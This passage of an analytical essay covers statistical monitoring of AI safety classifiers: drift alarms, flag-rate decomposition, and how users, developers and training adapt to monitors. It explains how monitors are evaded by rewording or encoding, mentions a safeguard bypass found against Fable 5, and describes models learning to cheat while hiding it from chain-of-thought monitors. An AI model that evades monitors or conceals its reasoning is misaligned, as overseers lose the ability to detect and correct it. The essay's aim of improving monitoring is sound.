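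Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a deployed model's error rate has risen. Before deployment, they calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower confidence limit for the error rate since deployment, and they raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is anytime-valid, which means that, with a stated probability, it holds at all times simultaneously. If the error rate never rises beyond the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, say 5%, however often the company checks. The method also works when labels arrive late or in batches.

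In a test of the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image consistently caused alarms, although a person would arguably find this the least harmful of the three distortions tested. The classifier handled the other two, which were blurring the digits and drawing zigzag lines across them.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is too high. Suppose the company wants an alarm if more than 90% of its flags are false. The gambler starts with $1. Each time reviewers read a random flag, the gambler's money grows by 3.3% if the flag is false and shrinks by 30% if it is correct. If exactly 90% of flags are false, the gambler breaks even on average, and if fewer are false, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the company can raise an alarm at $20. *On Continuous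 Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the same rule and raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum chance of a false alarm (5% here).

This guarantee makes detection slower. If 93% of flags are false from the start, the gambler needs about 540 reviews to reach $20. The delay is longer when the increase in error is smaller, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds.

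Detection also takes longer when the system worked well at first. If 86% of flags were false during the first 500 reviews, as in the running example, the gambler would have lost almost everything by then. After a rise to 93%, the gambler would need about 2,500 more reviews to reach $20. A test that averages errors since deployment has a similar weakness. In glide's second simulation, the chatbot's error rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the 30% threshold in week 18, but the anytime-valid alarm came only in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The test used a confidence level of only 70%, and a stricter test would have taken longer.

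The company can fix this by restarting the test, as CUSUM does when it resets a negative sum to zero. Before each bet, it tops the gambler up to one dollar if the gambler has less than that. This weakens the guarantee, because a test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. An alarm at $20 now guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 reviews on average. To raise that average to at least 1,000, the company has to wait until the gambler has $1,000, which takes up to about 1,250 reviews after the rise to 93%.

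### Adding an AI judge's labels

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) shorten the delay with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct an AI judge's labels.

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit for the model's normal error rate.
2. At each step, have a person label one new case, and have the judge label that case and 15 others.
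3. Estimate the current error rate as the person's verdict + η × (judge's error rate on the 15 cases − judge's verdict on the person's case). A verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the estimates from all steps so far and subtract a margin that makes the result an anytime-valid lower limit.
5. Raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from before deployment by more than the tolerance.

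Suppose the judge finds errors in six of the 15 cases and also in the person's case, which the person considers correct. With η at 0.5, the estimate for that step is 0 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1), or −0.3. An error rate can't be negative, but the estimates average out to the true rate over many steps, even if the judge is biased.

The weight η depends on how well the judge agreed with people over the previous 60 steps. It can't depend on the current step's labels, because that could bias the estimate. A large η widens the range of possible estimates, which increases the margin in step 4. The method can therefore be slower than using human labels alone if the judge is poor and the weight is fixed.

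In their test with language models, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and by step 280 its average error rate since the start was above the permitted level. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. The average time to alarm was 509 steps with the weakest judge they tested and 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The strongest judge saved about 80 human labels but required about 7,000 judge labels, which is a worthwhile trade if human reviews are expensive.

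Zhang and colleagues also ran the language-model test without a harmful change. The share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step. Most of their other experiments allowed a 25% total chance of a false alarm, with 20 percentage points assigned to the error rate after deployment. By their approximate formula for a simplified case, reducing those 20 points to 4 would double the delay.

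For a monitor, the company would apply this method to flagged exchanges and count each false flag as an error. In a random sample of all traffic, it would have to label about 2,000 exchanges to find one false flag.

Sparse labelling also delays detection. If reviewers label one case in 100, a change that comes just after a review goes unobserved for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that no rule that picks cases using only past labels can avoid this delay. One solution is to review more cases when the inputs change, while still basing the alarm on the review results. In experiments, this kept the delay nearly constant as the labelling budget shrank, but a harmless change in the inputs could make the system request almost every label.

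### Splitting a change in the flag rate

An alarm does not identify the cause. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that tools automate much of the detection but leave most of the investigation to people. There is little evidence that the tools work, since of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

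The company can start with the identity for the flag rate, from which it follows that

Δq = Δπ × (TPR − FPR) + π × ΔTPR + (1 − π) × ΔFPR,

where Δ is the change between two months and every other quantity is the average of the two. The three terms are the effects of prevalence, the TPR and the FPR. Flag counts and precision together can distinguish several of the possibilities:

| What changed | Flags per million exchanges | Precision |
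|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 580 | 14% |
| Prevalence doubled | 660 | 24% |
| TPR fell from 80% to 40% | 540 | 7% |
| FPR doubled | 1,080 | 7% |

The overall FPR can also rise because the traffic mix changed, even if the FPR for each kind of exchange stayed the same. To check for this, the company divides its traffic into groups, such as chemistry questions and everything else. If s is a group's share of traffic and q_g is its flag rate, then

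Δq = Σ Δs × q_g + Σ s × Δq_g,

again with averages for the quantities that have no Δ. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. The result depends on the choice of groups. If the company looked only at countries, a growing share of chemistry questions within each country would look like a change in the monitor.

### Testing the monitor on the same cases

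To find out whether a new version of the monitor caused the change, the company can run the old and new versions on the same traffic. Any difference in flags must then come from the monitor. Reviewers only need to read the exchanges on which the versions disagree, because exchanges that both flag add equally to both versions' error rates.

Suppose that both versions run on the same 10 million exchanges. Both flag 5,000 of them, the old version alone flags another 800, and the new version alone flags another 1,400. If reviewers find that 700 of the 800 and 1,350 of the 1,400 are harmless, the new version has 650 more false flags, and its FPR is 0.0065 percentage points higher.

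The company should also keep a fixed reference set of old exchanges and score it regularly. If the scores change, the monitor, the model it reads or the surrounding software has changed, even if nobody announced an update. If the scores stay the same, the cause probably lies in the traffic. Reviewers can also reread some old cases without seeing their earlier verdicts. If they now call more of those cases harmless, the policy or their interpretation of it may have shifted.

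Cloudflare, which protects websites from automated traffic, used the timing of one rise in false positives to find its cause. Means's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* explains that the company continually uses the same method to collect requests it is confident come from people or from bots. The company then measures accuracy separately for each model version and each kind of traffic, such as a browser or network. After an update to its bot detector, accuracy fell on home internet connections, where most users are people.

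Cloudflare was also rolling out a software release and didn't know at first whether the release was responsible. Engineers were installing it in one group of data centres at a time, and accuracy fell in the same order. They reversed the release before it reached most data centres, and accuracy recovered. A cause outside Cloudflare, such as a new browser, probably wouldn't have followed the company's installation schedule.

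### The doubled flag rate

In the running example, the flag count rose from 5,800 to 11,600, and unlabelled data could not show whether the prevalence of harm or the FPR had increased. About 57% of the 11,600 flags are correct if prevalence rose, but only about 7% are if the FPR rose.

If one of these two explanations had to be exactly right, reviewing a handful of flags would be enough to tell which. A harmful flag is about eight times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, and a harmless flag is a little less than half as likely. Two harmful flags in a row would therefore favour the first explanation by 68 to 1, and four harmless flags in a row would favour the second by about 22 to 1.

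But both harm and the FPR may have risen, so the company should review enough flags to estimate precision. Suppose reviewers read 100 random flags and find eight harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for precision is 3.5% to 15.2%, which rules out the 57% expected if only harm had risen. The FPR is now about 0.107%, with an interval of 0.098% to 0.112%, so it has roughly doubled. Finding 30 harmful flags would instead have indicated that both harm and false positives had increased.

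If they had found 57, that would have implied 6,600 correct flags. Even a perfect monitor would have produced only 1,000 at the old prevalence, so the company would have known that harm had risen. It would still have needed a better estimate of the TPR to know by how much.

The company now knows that the FPR rose and has to find out why. Its monitor gives the reference set the same scores as last month, so the company turns to the traffic:

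| | Exchanges last month | Flags | Exchanges this month | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100,000 | 2,200 (2.2%) | 400,000 | 8,200 (2.05%) |
| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 3,600 (0.036%) | 9,600,000 | 3,400 (0.035%) |

The overall flag rate rose by 0.058 percentage points. By the formula for groups, the change in mix added 0.063 points and changes within the groups subtracted 0.005. The FPR doubled because people asked four times as many chemistry questions, and the monitor has always wrongly flagged many of those. Going back to an older version would not help unless that version wrongly flagged fewer chemistry questions. The company could instead raise the threshold for the customers who sent the new questions, after checking how much harm the monitor would then miss.

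## How the people and developers being monitored adapt

Strategic adaptation is a change in behaviour that someone makes to avoid flags. It can alter the TPR and FPR even if the monitor and the policy stay the same. The chemistry questions that doubled the company's false-positive rate were not an example, because the people who asked them wanted to know about chemistry.

Users of a service adapt one request at a time, by rewording it, retrying it or giving up. Developers who build products on a model rework whatever part of a prompt or tool draws flags, which changes the requests of all their customers at once. AI developers can train the monitored model to behave better, but they may also train it, even unintentionally, only to look better to the monitor.

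### When evasion is worth the effort

Spammers adapted to monitoring early, because every filter that worked gave them a reason to write differently. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) analysed this problem formally in *Adversarial Classification*. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) place that work among early models of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They object that both sides can often win, as when a school admits a good student. Most people being monitored and the operator can both win too, since the operator doesn't want to flag harmless questions.

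In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees it and may change an input before Jury classifies it, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so changing a rejection to an acceptance is worth 2. Contestant therefore changes an input only if Jury would otherwise reject it and a change costing less than 2 would get it accepted.

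In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, which doesn't change the child's prospects.

Suppose a monitor would flag a request whose answer is worth $100 to the person asking, and rewording the request takes $100 worth of effort for each point it lowers the monitor's score. The person will reword the request if it scores less than one point above the threshold.

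An operator can respond by relying on features that are expensive to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the message no longer serves its purpose. A classifier designed around these costs was more accurate than a standard one, even when the estimates were roughly right and spammers did little gaming.

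In AI conversations, the dangerous answer is the closest equivalent to the malware link. A user can disguise a question in many ways but still needs the answer to contain the instructions. A monitor that reads answers should therefore be harder to evade than one that reads only questions, although users can ask for an encoded answer.

Designing the best classifier against strategic users is difficult in general. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cost functions with a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books, but proved that with arbitrary cost functions even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding local optima, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

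### What happens to the rates

A monitor can lose half its ability to catch harm while its flag rate barely changes. Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 75%.

If harmful parties can lower their scores by up to one point, those who would have scored between 2.33 and 3.33 can avoid being flagged, and the true-positive rate falls to 37%. To catch 75% of harmful parties again, the operator has to lower the threshold by one point.

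| | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 2.33 | 75% | 1.0% | 1.07% | 7.0% |
| Harmful parties adapt | 2.33 | 37% | 1.0% | 1.04% | 3.6% |
| Operator lowers the threshold | 1.33 | 75% | 9.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Harmless users adapt too | 1.33 | 75% | 1.0% | 1.07% | 7.0% |

In a million cases, the first round of adaptation reduces the number of flags from about 10,740 to 10,360. A control chart might detect the drop, but the operator could easily misread it, because a fall in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.96% would reduce the count by about as much.

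Precision would also fall to 3.6% if the monitor had scared off half of the harmful parties and the rest had not adapted. There would then be 375 correct flags, compared with 372 if all the harmful parties had stayed and adapted. But the monitor would miss 125 harmful cases in the first scenario and 628 in the second. Reviewing flags can't distinguish the two, because they differ almost entirely in the unflagged cases.

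Lowering the threshold restores the TPR but raises the number of false flags from about 10,000 to 92,000 per million cases. The increase depends on how far harmful parties can lower their scores. Restoring the TPR would raise the FPR to 3.4% if they could lower their scores by only half a point, and to 37% if they could lower them by two points.

### The burden on harmless users

Harmless users also dislike false flags, and some will reword their questions to avoid them. In the last row of the table, they too can lower their scores by up to one point. About 8% of harmless cases then avoid a flag only because users reworded them. Every rate returns to its original value, so an operator who looked only at the rates might conclude that nothing had happened. Rewording can also make the answers less useful. A nurse, for example, might leave out the name of a drug and get a vaguer answer.

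*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this cost as the social burden, which is the average cost that people who deserve a good outcome would have to incur to get it, whether or not they choose to do so. For a monitor, these people are the harmless users, and the good outcome is to avoid a flag. If cost is the number of points by which a user must lower a score, the burden in the example rises nearly 13-fold, from 0.0034 points per harmless case at the old threshold to 0.043 at the new one.

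Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can't avoid this trade-off between accuracy and the burden on deserving people. They assume that looking more deserving always takes more effort and that looking less deserving takes none. Under those conditions, any classifier has the same effects as one that accepts everyone whose probability of being deserving is above some threshold. If people did not adapt, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. When people do adapt, the institution can gain accuracy only by raising the threshold above 50%, which also increases the burden on the deserving.

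When an operator flags more cases, for whatever reason, harmless users have to do more to avoid being flagged. The argument about burden therefore doesn't depend on the operator aiming for accuracy, which is a poor goal for a monitor of rare harm.

Milli and colleagues show that the burden can also be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution protects itself better. They illustrate this with American credit scores. For a monitor, the group might be chemists. If their harmless questions score one point higher on average than other people's, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33 raises their false-positive rate from 9% to 37%, while everyone else's rises from 1% to 9%.

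Milli and colleagues conclude that the best policy often lies between ignoring adaptation and countering it completely. That seems right for spam or rude language. For a weapons monitor, an operator could reasonably accept a heavy burden on harmless users, but should then count that burden as a drawback and not treat a low measured false-positive rate as proof that the burden doesn't exist.

### When retuning settles down

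An operator who tunes a monitor on last month's cases is using data shaped by how people responded to last month's monitor. In the example, many harmful parties have reworded their requests to score just below 2.33. If the operator lowers the threshold to 2.20, the monitor catches all of them, and the TPR rises to 79% with an FPR of only 1.4%. When they reword again, the TPR drops to 42%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because people try to get a better result. In the paper's simulation of loan applicants, each person shifts a changeable feature, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the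 model gives it.

They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if

ε < γ / β,

where ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In plain terms, retraining settles down if people react mildly enough to each change.

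Suppose that harmful parties have lowered their average score from 3 to 2, and that they lower it by a further ε points for each point the operator takes off the threshold. Every month, the operator sets the threshold that would have caught 75% of last month's harmful cases. This is equivalent to minimising a squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so retuning settles down if ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5:

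| Retuning | Threshold | FPR | TPR after harmful parties react |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
| First | 1.33 | 9.2% | 57% |
| Second | 0.83 | 20% | 66% |
| Third | 0.58 | 28% | 71% |
| Eventually | 0.33 | 37% | 75% |

Each step is half as large as the one before. If ε were 0.2, the FPR would settle at 14%. If ε were 1, harmful parties would match every cut in the threshold. After four retunings, the monitor would then flag 95% of harmless cases and still catch only 37% of harmful ones.

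A stable model can have higher error than what Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error after people react to it. They prove that the two are close when reactions are mild and the loss is well behaved. The retuning rule above doesn't account for false flags, so it can settle at a threshold that few operators would choose. Compared with leaving the threshold at 2.33, it produces about 960 extra false flags for each extra harmful case it catches.

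Sometimes no stable model exists. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with each retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A monitor could get into a similar cycle if attackers can write in either of two languages and the operator trains only on last month's attacks, because the attackers would switch languages every month. Keeping old attacks in the training data would help break the cycle.

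Later work has relaxed the conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to a property of many standard learning methods: their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that picking at random from all the versions such a method has produced is approximately stable, however people react. But the operator may have to deploy a great many versions first, which is unrealistic for a monitor updated every few weeks.

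Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Attackers learn, so this assumption probably fails for monitors. Someone who has found a wording that lowers the score by a point will still know it after the operator restores the old threshold. The TPR would stay at 37%, and the operator could not reverse a month's decline by going back to an earlier version.

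### Making Fable 5's safeguards visible

Anthropic had to weigh false positives against evasion in June 2026, when it stopped secretly weakening Fable 5's answers about building frontier language models and switched to visible fallbacks. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb1, reproduces in full the 11 June post in which Anthropic's developer account on X explained the consequences. According to the post, Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. A visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, and this would "unfortunately mean more false positives while we improve the classifiers".

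Of Anthropic's statements at the time, only the post clearly attributes more false positives to visibility. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the first part of the post on his blog but not the sentence about visibility. A spokesperson who spoke to Goldman also warned of more false positives, but attributed them to refining the classifiers against new threats.

This reasoning fits the model of strategic classification, because a notice shows attackers which attempts have failed and so reduces the effort they waste. If each rewording independently had a 25% chance of getting past a monitor, someone who tried ten would have a 94% chance that at least one worked. Visible flags would show the attacker which ones worked, while a hidden safeguard would leave the attacker to work out which of the ten answers the system had weakened. If visibility halved the effort needed to evade the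 monitor in the earlier example, harmful parties could lower their scores by two points instead of one, and the FPR needed to catch 75% of them would rise from 9% to 37%.

Secrecy has limits as a defence, though. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer its rules from its decisions. A competent engineer might notice that Fable 5 gave oddly poor advice on one subject. Anthropic had also described the hidden safeguard in its system card, so anyone who read the card knew to look for it.

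A claim of "very few false positives" is also hard to check when the safeguard is hidden, because users can't appeal a flag they don't know about. A wrongly flagged researcher wouldn't know to reword the question or switch to another model, and might act on a bad answer. The visible version takes some of that researcher's time but allows a complaint. Anthropic's post asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said that these reports help the company tune the classifiers. Making a safeguard visible can therefore increase the number of false flags while reducing the harm from each one.

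It is unclear whether the change raised false positives, because Anthropic published no rate from before or after it. Its forecast of 0.03% of traffic was for the hidden version. There was also little time to observe the visible version, because the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, a day after the post, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

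The link between evasion and false positives is clearer with the new cybersecurity classifier that Fable 5 had when it returned. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained the classifier to block this technique, and it did so in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

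Those false positives may have added little protection. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in describing a bypass as minor, but it says US government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic also made its safety margin of blocked but probably harmless requests much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers still gets nothing dangerous. Lowering the threshold by a point in the worked example has the same effect, because it leaves a range of mostly harmless cases between the threshold and the serious harm, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic can shrink the margin as its classifiers improve, and its retraining of the biology classifier in August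 was a step toward that.

### Developers who build on a model

A developer has more reason to adapt than a single user, because one change to a product can remove thousands of flags. Suppose a study app adds the same paragraph about laboratory safety to every question it sends, and this paragraph causes 1,000 of the 5,000 false flags in the running example. If the developer spends an afternoon rewriting the paragraph so that it no longer causes those flags, the monitor's FPR falls from 0.05% to 0.04%, although neither the monitor nor the students' questions have changed.

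If the developer's software replaces words that tend to draw flags, it does so for every customer, including any who want to build a weapon. The change may therefore lower the true-positive rate, even though the developer meant only to stop false flags. The monitor's operator could notice a sudden drop in the developer's flag rate, but would have to read unflagged requests to find out whether the monitor was missing harmful ones.

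Operators influence this kind of adaptation through what they tell developers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that flagged requests on its API, the interface other companies' software uses, would return a reason for the flag. A reason helps honest and dishonest developers equally in finding the offending paragraph.

Public evidence about what developers do with this information is mostly anecdotal. In the replies that frb1 copied, one person welcomed the visible fallbacks because testers could now filter results by which model answered each prompt. Another complained that Fable 5 declined a security review it had suggested. A developer can't easily avoid that kind of flag by rewording a prompt, because the tool wrote the request. A third said they had to stop the fallback model, switch back to Fable 5 and try again. If many people do this, one harmless request can produce several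 flags.

### Training against a monitor

AI developers can change a model's behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score includes a penalty for flags, the model learns to avoid them. It might stop misbehaving or start misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and either change avoids the penalty equally well.

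The risk is easiest to see with monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks, and a monitor flags 80 of these because the model writes down its plan. The developer then penalises the model for being flagged. On 60 of the 80 tasks the model stops cheating, and on the other 20 it still cheats but no longer mentions it. Flags fall from 80 to zero, but the model still cheats on 40 tasks, including the 20 that the monitor originally missed. The monitor's TPR has fallen from 80% to zero.

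A model can learn to deceive without anyone intending it to. In Hardt and colleagues' example, parents buy books because that is cheaper than improving their child's education. Training likewise favours whichever change is easier to learn, so if leaving out a sentence the monitor would flag is easier than solving the task honestly, the model may learn to leave it out.

Choosing between versions of a model by their flag counts can have a similar effect, even without a penalty in training. Suppose a developer tests ten versions that behave equally well, so each should draw about 100 flags. The lowest count will average about 85 by chance. If the developer releases that version and publishes its test result, the published flag rate will be about 15% too low. If the versions differ in how openly they reason, choosing the one with the fewest flags also favours versions that hide more of their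 reasoning.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning. OpenAI warns in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that rewarding reasoning that looks well behaved can lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI says its earlier work showed this can happen, and that it has since had a policy against grading the chain of thought directly when training reasoning models.

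The policy was hard to follow. An automated check found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

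Anthropic made the same kind of mistake when a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training of Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 training episodes. A developer can therefore unknowingly spend months putting training pressure on the reasoning a monitor relies on. The exposure doesn't prove that these models learned to hide anything, since a grader may give the reasoning little weight.

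OpenAI has since repeated the rule as advice to others. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from 29 September 2026 that recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and penalising models that try to exploit their test environments. A grader that follows both rules has to judge cheating from what the model does. A model could still learn to cheat through actions that look innocent, but training would be less likely to remove the evidence from its reasoning, so a separate monitor that reads the reasoning might still catch it.

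Reasoning may become less informative even when it is hidden from graders. OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability by much, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. In November 2026 it was more pessimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write.

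OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a monitor that reads chains of thought could lose recall from one model generation to the next even if no grader sees the reasoning. Such a monitor cannot flag a cyberattack plan that the model never writes down. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

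## Measuring error rates while the monitored adapt

When harmful parties reworded their requests in the earlier example, the monitor's TPR fell from 75% to 37% while its flag rate barely changed. Reviewers who read a random sample of all traffic would still get an unbiased estimate, because they label what people are sending now. But harm is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. Operators can also use measurements that require less review, but each depends on an assumption that adaptation can make false.

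### Seeded test cases

An operator can insert harmful cases of its own and count how many the monitor flags. Suppose the company in the running example mixes 400 harmful requests into its traffic and the monitor flags 320. The TPR on these requests is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about four million random exchanges to find 400 real cases.

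Airports have long tested their screeners this way, using software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was fictional. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected images, the screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half.

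Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than they found of the projected images. Detection rates on the projected images were good for ranking screeners but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

One likely reason is that some projected images are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for threats inside a bag. If screeners caught 98% of the unrealistic images and 80% of the realistic ones, their measured hit rate would be 86%.

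Familiarity with the test cases can also raise the measured hit rate. The hit rate on projected images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. An AI monitor has the same advantage if its developer trains it on the seeded cases.

The rise also made the test less informative. For 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, each screener had to be tested on 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when most screeners were close to the maximum score. A company that compares two versions of a monitor will likewise learn little from seeded cases that both versions nearly always catch.

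Adaptation creates a more serious problem, because a stored set of attacks stays the same as people change their behavior. In the earlier example, seeded cases written before people reworded their requests would still give a TPR of 75% after the real TPR had fallen to 37%. The old cases remain useful in the fixed reference set, which shows whether the monitor itself has changed.

To estimate the current TPR, the company needs seeded cases that resemble current attacks. It can't just copy the attacks it has recently caught, because those are the ones its monitor can detect. It could instead ask red-teamers to keep rewording their requests until they get past the monitor. The estimate would depend on their skill and on how long they had, so the company should report both with the TPR.

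### Pile-ups below a threshold

People who adapt to a known threshold may leave evidence just below it. US banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a single day, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Some customers split their deposits to avoid being reported, a practice called structuring. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, gives deposits of $9,900 on several days as an example.

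If nobody adapted, there should be about as many deposits just below $10,000 as just above it, apart from the effect of round numbers. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Sort the deposits into narrow bins, none of which covers both sides of the limit.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bin counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the limit.
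3. Compare the heights of the two curves at the limit.

The measure of the jump is

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

If the curves reach 250 deposits per bin just above the limit and 400 just below, θ is ln(250 / 400), or −0.47, a drop of about 38%. The test checks whether a jump this large could be due to chance. McCrary tried it on elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at 50% of the vote, but he found a clear one in House votes on bills, where members can coordinate.

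The round-number problem is serious for cash, because people like to deposit exactly $10,000. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) deals with a similar problem in trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. Some countries required exchanges to check the identity of customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros. On those exchanges, trades generally piled up just below the limit. Exchanges that had to check everyone or no one showed no such pile-up, and there were few pile-ups at the comparison values of 500 and 1,500. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the limit, the share of trades just below it rose on exchanges there but not on unregulated exchanges.

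Nershi describes most of the pile-ups as two to three times the expected number of trades. But the paper's formula divides the total excess by the expected count in one 10-dollar bin, and the range below the limit contains ten bins. The excess therefore seems to be about 20% to 30% of the expected trades in that range, which is still considerable.

A pile-up of cases just below the threshold measures how many cases people have moved there, not the monitor's true-positive or false-positive rate. Some of those cases may be harmless, since honest customers may also stay below the threshold to avoid paperwork. The operator can estimate how many are harmless by reviewing a random sample of cases from just below the threshold.

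The test works best when people know the threshold and can control their score exactly, as depositors can. McCrary distinguishes this from partial control, where chance also affects the score. The density can then stay smooth even if everyone tries to influence their score. Most users of an AI model have only partial control, because they see neither the threshold nor their score.

In the earlier example, about 380 harmful cases out of a million moved from above the threshold of 2.33 to below it. The monitor's TPR would be 37% however far below the threshold they landed, but the distance affects whether an operator could notice the change. If the people behind these cases could see their scores and stopped within a tenth of a point of the threshold, that band would hold about 3,380 cases instead of 3,000. An operator could notice that increase, because chance variation is only about 55. If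 the cases instead spread across the full point below the threshold, the same band would gain only 38 cases, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

Banks also set their own confidential alert thresholds, and a density test can help them check whether these have leaked. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested two thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. It fitted a curve to the transactions far from each threshold, used the curve to predict the number near it, and checked for more transactions than predicted below the threshold and fewer above. It found no evidence of splitting. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, and the distribution of transactions did not differ significantly before and after.

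This doesn't rule out that a few criminals knew the thresholds. In simulations, the method always detected splitting when criminals split 0.5% of transactions. When they split 0.1%, it missed the splitting among 50,000 transactions and detected it among 250,000 in two of three versions of the analysis.

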